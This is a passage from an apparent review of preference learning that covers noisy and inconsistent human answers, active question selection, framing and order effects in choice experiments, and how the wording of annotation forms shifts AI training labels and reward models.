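Castro and Nowak's rates describe the worst case over all curves of a given flatness, when the assistant does not know the curve's exact shape. Random questioning does better if the assistant knows that answers follow the logistic model and knows β, because it can then also learn from answers far from the threshold. When β is 1, the optimal-design formula from the previous section gives 0.25 units of information for an answer at θ. Random prices between 0 and 16 dollars give about 0.062 units on average, about a quarter as much.

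| Largest acceptable error | No errors, halving | No errors, random | Logistic errors, active | Logistic errors, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 4 | 30 | about 61 | about 246 |
| 5 cents | 8 | 318 | about 6,100 | about 24,600 |

The figures for logistic errors are for 95% confidence. They use a large-sample approximation and leave out the first few questions an active method needs to find the right neighbourhood.

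Without errors, the advantage of halving grows from about 7-fold to 40-fold as the required precision increases. With logistic errors and a β of 1, it stays at 4-fold regardless of the required precision. This ratio is roughly β times the width of the starting range, divided by 4, so it would be about 12 for a user with a β of 3 and about 2 for one with a β of 0.5. Active selection therefore saves the least for users with a low β, who need the most questions.

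### How often non-experts contradict themselves

Researchers can estimate how noisy answers about values are by asking the same question twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), the kidney-allocation study mentioned earlier, repeated six of the 60 comparisons in every session, changing only the order of presentation. On the controversial comparisons, participants departed from their own majority answers 10 to 18% of the time on average, and they did so more often when they took longer to answer.

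If these were constant error rates, the storage task would take at least 8 to 13 answers on average instead of 4. An active system would probably face more errors, because it looks for comparisons that each person finds close, whereas the researchers gave everybody the same preselected comparisons to repeat. The measure also understates random error. Someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their own majority only about 38% of the time, not 50%, because the majority is whichever side came up more often.

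The study had fewer than 50 participants. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger follow-up by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Each comparison described two patients by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average. They did so least often when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly split.

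The researchers also fitted a logistic model to each person's other answers and used it to estimate how closely matched the two patients were for that person. People changed their answers more often when the patients were more closely matched, as the logistic choice model predicts. People who considered more features also changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than "random noise", but random errors can be more common on harder questions and still favour neither option. Their stronger evidence is that some people's weights shifted between sessions. Part of the 6 to 20% is therefore real change, which more answers would not average out.

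Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were least stable, in both their answers and their fitted weights, with the 147 who were most stable. When a neural network trained on each person's answers predicted that person's new answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

People differ a great deal in how consistent they are. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the spread around the average was 14 to 15 percentage points, about as large as the average itself. This variation matters when a company pools answers. Suppose half of its annotators err 5% of the time and half err 35% of the time. If the system doesn't record who gave which answer, it has to treat every answer as having a 20% error rate, and each one provides 0.28 bits. If it weights answers by each annotator's known error rate, they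 provide 0.39 bits on average, or 40% more. Almost all of that information comes from the more accurate half.

### Questions that people can answer

Expected information gain favours questions that people can answer because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about what to choose, as Bıyık and colleagues explain.

In simulations of four robot tasks, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. The simulations used 100 randomly generated sets of preferences, and the answers followed the logistic model. Information gain helped most in the early questions. This fits the storage example, where the first question separates users with very different values of θ, and most of them find it easy to answer. Once only similar values are left, every informative question is hard to answer.

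Another way to reduce errors is to let people say that they can't decide. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option and a parameter δ (delta) for the smallest difference that a person can notice. In the storage example, their model reads:

P(private plan) = σ(β(θ − c) − δ)

P(standard plan) = σ(β(c − θ) − δ)

The remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With θ at 9, c at 8 and both β and δ at 1, the user picks the private plan 50% of the time, the standard plan 12% and "About Equal" 38%. Without this option, the user wrongly picks the standard plan 27% of the time. "About Equal" is also informative because it suggests θ is close to 8. Altogether, the answer provides 0.27 units of information instead of 0.20, if people use the option the way the model assumes.

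In the simulations, the option consistently reduced wrong answers. Information gain learned faster than volume removal whether or not users had the option. However, the simulated users followed the same model that the system used to interpret their answers, and the later study with real people did not offer the option.

For that study, Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people for a task with a physical Fetch robot reaching around obstacles. To make their answers more consistent, participants were first asked to rank the task's features, which were described in plain language. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, without knowing which method had chosen each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said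 whether they could tell the two options apart.

People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those tasks, the researchers showed each participant one movement per method, optimised for the preferences learned by that method. Participants significantly preferred the movement from the information-gain method.

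The study is small, but its final comparison is useful because it tested what the robot had learned as well as how people felt about the questions. That comparison set information gain only against volume removal, which is known to pick nearly identical options. Information gain might not have the same advantage over random questions when real people answer.

### When a less consistent person is more informative

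A system can learn how strong a person's preference is from the mistakes they make. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two options, A and B, where A is slightly better. Someone who never errs always picks A, so the system learns which option is better but not by how much. If the person sometimes mixes up similar options, they pick B now and then, and the system can infer from the share of B answers that the gap is small.

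The storage assistant would face this problem if it could ask only about a price difference of 5 dollars. For a user whose θ is 9, the private plan is then worth 4 dollars more than it costs. A user with a β of 3 practically always accepts, whether θ is 9 or 14. A user with a β of 0.5 accepts 88% of the time at a θ of 9 and 99% at a θ of 14. Under the optimal-design formula, when θ is 9, an answer from the more erratic user provides almost 500 times as much information about θ. This advantage disappears at a β of zero, where answers are coin tosses and provide no information about θ.

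Barnett and colleagues used this to decide whom to ask. For each question, their method calculates how much an answer from each available person should reduce the error in the estimate, then asks the person whose answer should reduce it most. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations with three unknown weights, for cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. The 21 simulated people had values of β from 0 to 4, and the system asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. This method worked better than either always asking the most consistent person or choosing someone at random. The system began with consistent people, who quickly showed which restaurants were better, then asked less consistent people to find out how much better they were.

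The system in these simulations drew its pairs of restaurants at random. A system that can also adjust the options has less reason to ask an erratic person. The storage assistant can move the price towards 9 dollars, where a user with a β of 3 provides 36 times as much information as one with a β of 0.5. If the assistant can set any price, the more consistent user is always at least as good to ask, because the assistant could imitate the erratic user's answers by adding random amounts to the price. Barnett and colleagues' result matters most when the options are fixed and have no price, as when people compare two finished chatbot responses.

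Their method also needs to know each person's β. Otherwise, a system that infers the strength of a preference from the error rate will mistake someone who answers carelessly for someone who is indifferent between the options.

### What a wrong β does to the estimate

Most of the savings in this section depend on knowing how noisy the answers are. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) makes this point about Castro and Nowak's results, which rely on an algorithm that uses the noise parameters to choose its questions. Barnett and colleagues note that wrong models of how people decide often lead to poor estimates.

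Suppose the user's θ is 9 and β is 1, and the assistant asks only about 8 dollars. The user accepts 73% of the time. To turn this share into an estimate, the assistant has to assume a β:

estimate of θ = 8 + (true β / assumed β) × (9 − 8)

The assistant arrives at 10 dollars if it assumes a β of 0.5 and 8.50 dollars if it assumes a β of 2. It misreads the user's random errors in a systematic way, so more answers only make it more confident in the wrong figure.

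Active selection partly corrects this. The user accepts half the time at 9 dollars whatever β is, so an assistant that keeps moving its questions towards that point will eventually find it, but it will misjudge how close it is. Suppose it assumes a β of 1.5 when the true value is 1, and stops once it calculates a 95% chance of being within 50 cents of θ. By the same large-sample approximation as before, it stops after about 27 questions instead of 61, and its actual chance of being that close is about 74%.

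Assuming too high a β also makes early mistakes harder to undo. If every θ from 0 to 16 starts out equally likely and the user refuses the private plan at 8 dollars, an assistant that assumes a β of 1 still assigns a 9% probability to θ being above 8, while one that assumes a β of 3 assigns only 3%. Castro and Nowak observe that many practical active learners do well with a few labels but later do worse than random questioning, and suggest that the first few labels had "side-tracked" them.

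Assuming too much noise is safer than assuming too little. Castro and Nowak's *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* gives a more general form of Burnashev and Zigangirov's guarantee, in which the assistant updates its probabilities as though the error rate were higher than it is. If the true rate is 10%, the guarantee is strongest when the assistant assumes 25%. If the assumed rate is at or below the true rate, the formula gives no guarantee, although the method may still work.

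When an assistant is estimating several values at once, a wrong β can distort which ones seem to matter most. Suppose a user cares equally about privacy and speed, and the better option in a typical question about either is ahead by 3 units of utility. The user answers carefully about privacy (β = 1) and picks the better option 95% of the time, but answers carelessly about speed (β = 0.5) and picks it 82% of the time. An assistant that assumes a β of 1 for both will conclude that the user cares half as much about speed as about privacy.

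Bıyık and colleagues show how a system can learn β during the questioning by treating it as another unknown and averaging the information gain over its plausible values. In the storage example, the system must then ask questions that would otherwise be a poor choice, because at 9 dollars the user accepts half the time whatever the value of β, so the system learns nothing about β from the answers. If the true β is 1, the D-optimal way to learn both θ and β is to split the questions between two prices, about 1.54 dollars above and below θ, where the user errs about 18% of the time.

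This works because the price gives the assistant a scale in dollars. Choices between two chatbot responses usually have no such scale, so asking more questions of the same kind cannot separate weak preferences from careless answers.

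## How phrasing changes people's answers

An equivalent rewording changes the words of a question but keeps its options and outcomes, as with the storage assistant's "privacy adds 8 dollars" and "dropping privacy saves 8 dollars". If the assistant instead asked whether the user would pay 8 dollars a month to keep hackers away from their files, that would be a different question, because the original didn't mention a possible break-in. A user could answer the two differently without being inconsistent.

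*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes two things that researchers call "framing". One is describing the same fact in different words. Beef that is 80% lean is also 20% fat, so a buyer who pays more under the first label is reacting to the wording. The other is changing the emphasis. Calling government aid to the poor a humanitarian act rather than a spending problem directs people to different considerations. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, of which about 60% changed the emphasis and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions. Much of the research on framing therefore compares different questions rather than different wordings of the same question.

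### Lives saved and lives lost

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the best-known example of people answering differently when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the first version, 152 students read that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure programme. In the second version, 155 other students read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. These outcomes are the same as in the first version, but only 22% chose the sure programme.

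Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, and "die" suggests one at which everyone lives. Each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, which Kühberger quotes, the value of gaining x is x^0.88. If we ignore how people weigh probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so people take the sure programme. In the second version, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of 186, so people gamble. The theory also gives losses about twice the weight of gains, but this doesn't affect the choice in the second version because it applies equally to both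 programmes.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar reversal with money. In one game, players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. Before the game began, they chose whether they would receive a sure 30 dollars or an 80% chance of 45 dollars if they got through, and 74% chose the 30 dollars. Another group chose between a 25% chance of 30 dollars and a 20% chance of 45 dollars. These are the same overall odds as in the first game, but only 42% chose the 30 dollars. One participant in ten, selected at random, played for real money.

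### When the wording carries a hint

Researchers dispute whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. Each version gives only part of the sure programme's outcome, either 200 people saved or 400 deaths. DeKay (2026) explains in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that some psychologists think people read these numbers as "at least 200" and "at least 400". Someone who hears that 200 people will be saved, and so expects 250 survivors, can reasonably prefer the sure programme, because the gamble saves 200 on average. Someone who hears that 400 will die, and so expects 450 deaths, can reasonably prefer the gamble.

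A complete description removes this ambiguity by saying that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. In most earlier experiments, the framing effect disappeared when descriptions were complete. DeKay and Dou's 2024 model offers an explanation. It scores a description +1 if it gives only the good side, −1 if it gives only the bad side and 0 if it gives both. People's leaning towards the gamble is the gamble's score minus the sure programme's. The usual description of the gamble gives both sides and scores 0, so the leaning is −1 when the sure programme "saves 200" and +1 when "400 die". With complete descriptions, both options score 0 and the model predicts no framing effect.

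DeKay and Dou tested every combination of complete and incomplete descriptions on 1,427 people. Depending on which halves they left out, the framing effect ranged from stronger than usual to reversed. The model predicted the choices well, but an effect remained even with complete descriptions. Only 97 people were in that comparison, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, aiming for 480 in the same comparison, and the effect persisted. What people infer from missing information can explain part of the framing effect, but probably not all of it.

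The storage assistant's wording may also hint at which plan is the normal choice. "Privacy adds 8 dollars" suggests the standard plan, while "dropping privacy saves 8 dollars" suggests the private one. A sensible user might take this as advice about what most people need. If the assistant picked the wording arbitrarily, it will still mistake the user's response to the hint for information about θ.

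### Choosing, rejecting and pricing

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, predicted that asking which of two plans a user wants would often lead to a different plan than asking which one to rule out, even though rejecting one means taking the other. Shafir expected this because people give more weight to good points when choosing and to bad points when rejecting, and tested it with pairs in which one option had more good points and more bad points than the other.

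Suppose a storage plan has excellent privacy, which adds 3 units of utility, and slow uploads, which subtract 3. A rival plan is average on both and scores zero. If people give good points 20% more weight when choosing, the first plan is ahead by 0.6, and the logistic model with β at 1 predicts that they choose it 65% of the time. If they give bad points 20% more weight when rejecting, the same plan is behind by 0.6, and the model predicts that they reject it 65% of the time. The two percentages add up to 130, but for consistent people they would add up to 100.

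Shafir's participants showed this pattern, and *Choosing versus rejecting* extends the finding to decisions with more than two options. Later evidence is weaker. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and found a significant effect in the original direction for only 15 of the findings. *Accentuation and compatibility*, a later replication of Shafir's experiments, reports that the project's partial test of his finding did not support it.

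Asking people to price two options instead of choosing between them can also reverse which one they rank higher. An 80% chance of winning 5 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 40 dollars are both worth 4 dollars on average. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between bets of these two kinds and later bid for each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet with the likelier win often bid more for the one with the larger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, so the prize influences the price more than the odds do. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals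 among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Setting a price and choosing between bets differ in more than wording, but a person with a fixed utility for each bet would rank the bets the same way in both tasks. A designer who checked the storage assistant's estimate by asking users what they would pay for privacy could get a figure that contradicts the users' own choices. The designer would not be able to tell from the mismatch which was wrong.

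### Order, agreement and "don't know"

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees to judge versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

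The sidetrack case had an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of the midpoint, when it came first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when it came second. The pushing case's average moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The order also changed how people compared the two acts. When the sidetrack case came first, 24% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second.

Participants also answered two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, one about saving people and one about deaths. Their answers to the second problem shifted towards the answer people usually gave to the first problem's wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that this counts against the "at least" explanation, because if people were just reading the numbers as minimums, the same wording should have produced the same answers whether it came first or second.

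The order of the options within a question can also affect people's answers. DeKay notes that listing the sure option first sometimes enlarges the framing effect, and therefore randomized the order.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Suppose 20% of users agree automatically and the rest are evenly split on whether privacy is worth 8 dollars a month. Then 60% will agree that it is worth 8 dollars, and 60% will also agree that it is not. If β is 1, an assistant that ignores this habit will estimate the typical θ at about 8.40 dollars from the first statement and 7.60 from the second. Asking users to pick one of two named plans avoids the problem because there is no statement to agree with.

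Offering a "don't know" option matters most when people have no settled view. Kühberger notes that Tversky and Kahneman did not let people say they were indifferent, and that most later studies don't either. Suppose 40% of users have no view about paying 8 dollars for privacy, the others are evenly split, and the wording determines how everyone without a view answers. Then 70% would accept with one wording and 30% with the other. If everyone without a view said "don't know" instead, 30% would accept with both wordings. But people who do have a preference can also choose "don't know" to avoid thinking.

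The "About Equal" answer that Bıyık and colleagues modelled suggests that θ is close to 8 dollars, but "don't know" does not. A user who answers "don't know" may have a θ of 3 or 14 dollars and never have thought about it. If the assistant treated "don't know" as "About Equal", it would wrongly move its estimate towards 8 dollars.

### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report framing effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kühberger collects several estimates for gain and loss wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral questions, with 49,564 participants.

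| Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Framing studies with about 30,000 participants, pooled in 1998 | 0.31 |
| Update of that analysis, corrected for publication bias, 2018 | 0.52 |
| Disease problem, repeated by many laboratories, 2014 | 0.60 |
| Disease problem, over 100,000 people in 49 countries, 2022 (a closely related measure) | 0.61 |
| Moral judgements, 2021 | 0.50 |
| Moral judgements, corrected for publication bias, 2021 | 0.22 |

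Publication bias arises when journals print studies that found an effect and leave out those that didn't. McDonald and colleagues saw signs of it, since small studies with weak effects were scarce and many results fell right at the threshold for statistical significance. When they corrected for it by adding 93 hypothetical missing results, the average effect dropped from 0.50 to 0.22.

The lower figure may be too low for the disease problem. The 2014 replication pooled the results of every laboratory, regardless of outcome, and still found an effect of 0.60. The size of the effect is less certain for other moral questions, because 207 of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario came from the disease problem or adaptations of it. They found a slightly smaller effect in scenarios with no lives at risk (0.43, compared with 0.51 when lives were at risk),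 but the difference was not significant.

The disease problem has replicated well, but its effect is smaller than it first appeared. Tversky and Kahneman found a gap of 50 percentage points between the two wordings. In a 1999 analysis of more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. A 2022 study that varied the subject, the amounts, the probabilities and the order of the options found an average gap of about 26 points.

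A gap of 22 points would still affect the storage assistant's estimates. If a change of wording raised one user's chance of accepting the private plan from 41% to 63%, and β were 1, the two wordings would give estimates of θ about 90 cents apart. That is about four times the typical random error of 23 cents left after 100 answers at a single price in the earlier example.

The average effect of wording does not show how much it affects any one person. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for treating the gap between two groups as the share of people whose judgement depends on the wording. If 63% choose the sure option under one wording and 41% under the other, the share who would switch could be anywhere from 22% to 96%, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. There is also no simple way to identify the people who would switch. Kühberger finds no consistent link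 between framing effects and thinking style, and only a slight one with skill with numbers.

The evidence for other kinds of framing is weaker. Messages that stress the benefits of acting and those that stress the harms of not acting differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.10, and more recent analyses give mixed results. In studies of food, gain wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. Positive and negative labels such as "lean" and "fat" seem to change judgements, but Kühberger knows of no analysis that pools such studies across subjects, and the effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product. The storage question involves no gamble, so it is more like these labels than like the disease problem, where the evidence is strongest.

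### Whether expertise protects people

If framing effects came from not knowing the subject, experts should be less prone to them. Some philosophers have used this reasoning to defend their reliance on intuitions about imagined cases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' moral intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

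Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Their 2015 study gave expertise a better chance to help. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first disaster problem that participants saw, they chose the gamble this often:

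| Group | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The difference between the two groups' framing effects was not statistically significant. Encouraging careful thought did not reduce the effects either. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the others, but the wording and order affected them just as much.

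Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects were no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects, or among the 13% who claimed expertise in them. The share of ethics specialists who rated the two trolley cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when the sidetrack case came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. With only 99 specialists in this comparison, the difference between the two increases fell just short of significance, so it does not show that specialists are more susceptible.

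One of their earlier findings did not replicate. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they saw the cases in one order, and 46% did when they saw them in the other. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2015 the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could explain. Order may therefore affect judgements about particular cases more reliably than judgements about general principles.

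Studies of other groups found similar results. Tversky and Kahneman saw their reversal among university faculty and physicians as well as students. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and non-students on moral questions.

Preference-learning systems get most of their answers from non-experts, but experts' answers would probably shift with the framing too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think that training with feedback, or changing how people encounter the options, may reduce framing effects more than expertise or reflection does.

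## Phrasing effects in data collected to train AI

Most experiments on wording use questions about diseases, bets or runaway boxcars. The people who supply training data for AI systems answer different questions, such as which of two movements is better or how harmful a request to a chatbot is. Few researchers have varied the wording of these questions, and those who did often changed their meaning as well.

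### Three questions about the same paths

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the question in the simple game mentioned earlier. A vehicle drives across a grid. A move normally loses 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

People can sensibly judge such paths in two ways, by partial return, which is the points scored so far, or by regret, which measures how far a path's moves fall short of the best available ones. Suppose that on one path the vehicle drives three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last square, while on the other it drives three squares towards the destination. The first path has the better partial return, with −2 points against −3. But it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination,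 so its best possible final score is 5 points lower, and the second path is better on regret. An RLHF system has to be built on the assumption that people judge in one particular way, and for most systems that is partial return.

Three groups of nine people compared pairs of paths. Each person compared 50 pairs, and all three groups covered the same pairs. The first group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" The second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would make people judge by partial return. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which the researchers hoped would make people judge by regret.

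When asked about immediate outcomes, people chose the path with more points 65.2% of the time, significantly more than the 54.8% for the neutral question. The question about decision-making made no clear difference. People chose the path with less regret 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the neutral question. This may be because most participants already seemed to judge the paths by the quality of the decisions.

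The researchers then learned reward functions from each group's answers and checked how often these led a simulated driver to a near-optimal score. Both new questions led to better results than the neutral one when the learning method assumed the way of judging that matched the question. The researchers compared the results using graphs, without a significance test. The question about decision-making improved the learned functions without measurably changing the answers, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

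The samples were also small and selective. The researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 people they recruited, for poor understanding or inattention, and couldn't find a tenth suitable person for the question about decision-making. Their significance tests treated each answer as independent, although each person gave about 49. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the second group's 437 answers would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

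In a follow-up with ten people per question, the researchers added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision can turn out badly. A driver who sensibly enters a tunnel and comes out far from the destination has no regret, but does badly on a third measure, change in expected return, which also counts luck. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by this third measure, and reused the decision-making question to encourage them to judge by regret.

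Neither question moved answers significantly towards its intended measure, and the "start with" question moved them significantly towards regret instead. The researchers had picked the wordings for the first experiment by voting among themselves. The follow-up suggests that designers can't reliably guess how a wording will affect answers and need to test it on the people who will answer.

These experiments changed the question, so someone can say without contradiction that one path has better immediate outcomes and the other reflects better decisions. A problem arises when a developer records both answers as "preferences" and uses the same formula to learn from them.

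Showing people extra information had a larger effect than changing the question. In another experiment, with 39 to 43 people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed each path's points beside it without telling anyone to use them. This raised the share of answers favouring the path with more points from 48.6% to 75.3%. Showing regret instead raised the share favouring the path with less regret from 55.9% to 75.8%. The comparison with the wording experiment is rough, because the participants came from a different website and saw different paths.

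### Ratings of similarly worded requests

Researchers can't measure wording effects in most RLHF data, because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got around this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Using a language model, they found seven pairs of requests with similar meanings that the same people had rated, and judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words.

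| Subject of the pair | Average rating of each version | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the 281 observations differed by more than 30 points and 70.8% differed by 15 or less. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

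Random error could also produce differences this large. For the app requests, the two averages are only about 1 point apart, so the people who rated the first version higher roughly cancelled out those who rated it lower. Either random error or a wording effect that pushes different people in opposite directions would produce this pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require people to rate an identical request twice, which nobody in PluriHarms did. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points, 16.7% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points even if wording had no effect.

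Errors of this size are plausible. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, and found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

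The reactor requests are better evidence of a systematic shift, because their averages differ by 15 points. But the two versions describe slightly different actions, since one involves ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, and the other involves suppressing automatic shutdowns and maximising power. The other pairs also differ in content. One app request specifies "without exploiting them" while the other asks for detailed steps, and one Goldman Sachs request is about senior executives in general while the other is about the current chief executive. A careful rater could give the two requests in any of these pairs different scores because of these differences. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could regard any difference in wording as meaningful.

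Differences are also harder to detect near the ends of the scale. A person who rates one Goldman Sachs request at 6 can't rate the other more than 6 points lower, and hardly anyone would consider it harmful enough to rate it 30 points higher. Excluding that pair raises the share of large differences from 16.7% to 23%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which pairs are in the dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated both versions of two harm requests. The average rating shifted between versions by a mean of 17.7 points across the two requests, but the shift was significant for only one of them.

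The survey's results are hard to reconcile. The reported average and spread imply shifts of about 26 points for one pair and 10 for the other, but only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any rating by 15 points or more. For the average to shift by 26 points, those two would have had to move across almost the entire scale and everyone else nearly 15 points in the same direction. Because the survey had so few participants and its figures appear to contain an error, it adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

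### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers might hope to reduce these problems by discarding inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. However, they measured inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within a subject, without using reworded requests. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

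inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all requests. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65.

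To see how this affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%. The verdict flipped for 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% appears to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

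A low ratio may also indicate something other than stable preferences. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from dangerous ones gets a higher ratio than someone who rates every privacy request at 90. Removing people with high ratios could therefore remove some of the most careful raters.

The scale's upper limit can also make strict raters look more consistent. Suppose one person rates five requests in a theme 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. A stricter person considers each request 30 points more harmful, but the scale stops at 100, so their ratings are 70, 85, 100, 100 and 100. The variance of the stricter person's ratings is 144, compared with 450 for the first person's, though both people are equally sure of their views. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for this only partly, because harmless requests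 still spread out the stricter person's ratings. The limit could therefore explain some of the link between low ratios and high harm ratings.

Screening people in advance would not be easy either, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the reward models trained on their answers, but they show that the choice of raters can change the training labels, whatever the ratio measures.

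### How the form changes the trained model

Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a labelling form give better evidence of the form's effect. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues asked people whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They arranged the same two questions in five ways. One version showed both on one screen, while the others separated them and varied the order.

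The share of tweets that people labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. The researchers then trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, separately on the labels from each version. The models differed in accuracy and predictions, and they improved at different rates with more data. The change between versions is closer to an equivalent rewording than the change in the path experiment, because the questions about each tweet stayed the same. The labels may have differed because people who see both questions together use "hate speech" only for the worst tweets, since they can call the others offensive.

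In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators either score each chatbot response from 1 to 7 or choose the better of two. The preferences inferred from the scores disagreed with the direct choices about 60% of the time. Sometimes people gave a higher score to the response with more information but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers were similarly inconsistent when they bid more for bets they had not chosen.

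Some disagreement between scores and comparisons is unavoidable, because two responses can get the same score even though a person would prefer one in a direct comparison. The researchers found a larger problem when they evaluated language models trained on each kind of feedback. The model trained on comparisons did better than the one trained on scores when evaluators compared responses, but not when they scored them. A developer who uses the same kind of feedback for training and testing could therefore think a model has improved in general when it has only improved on that kind of feedback.

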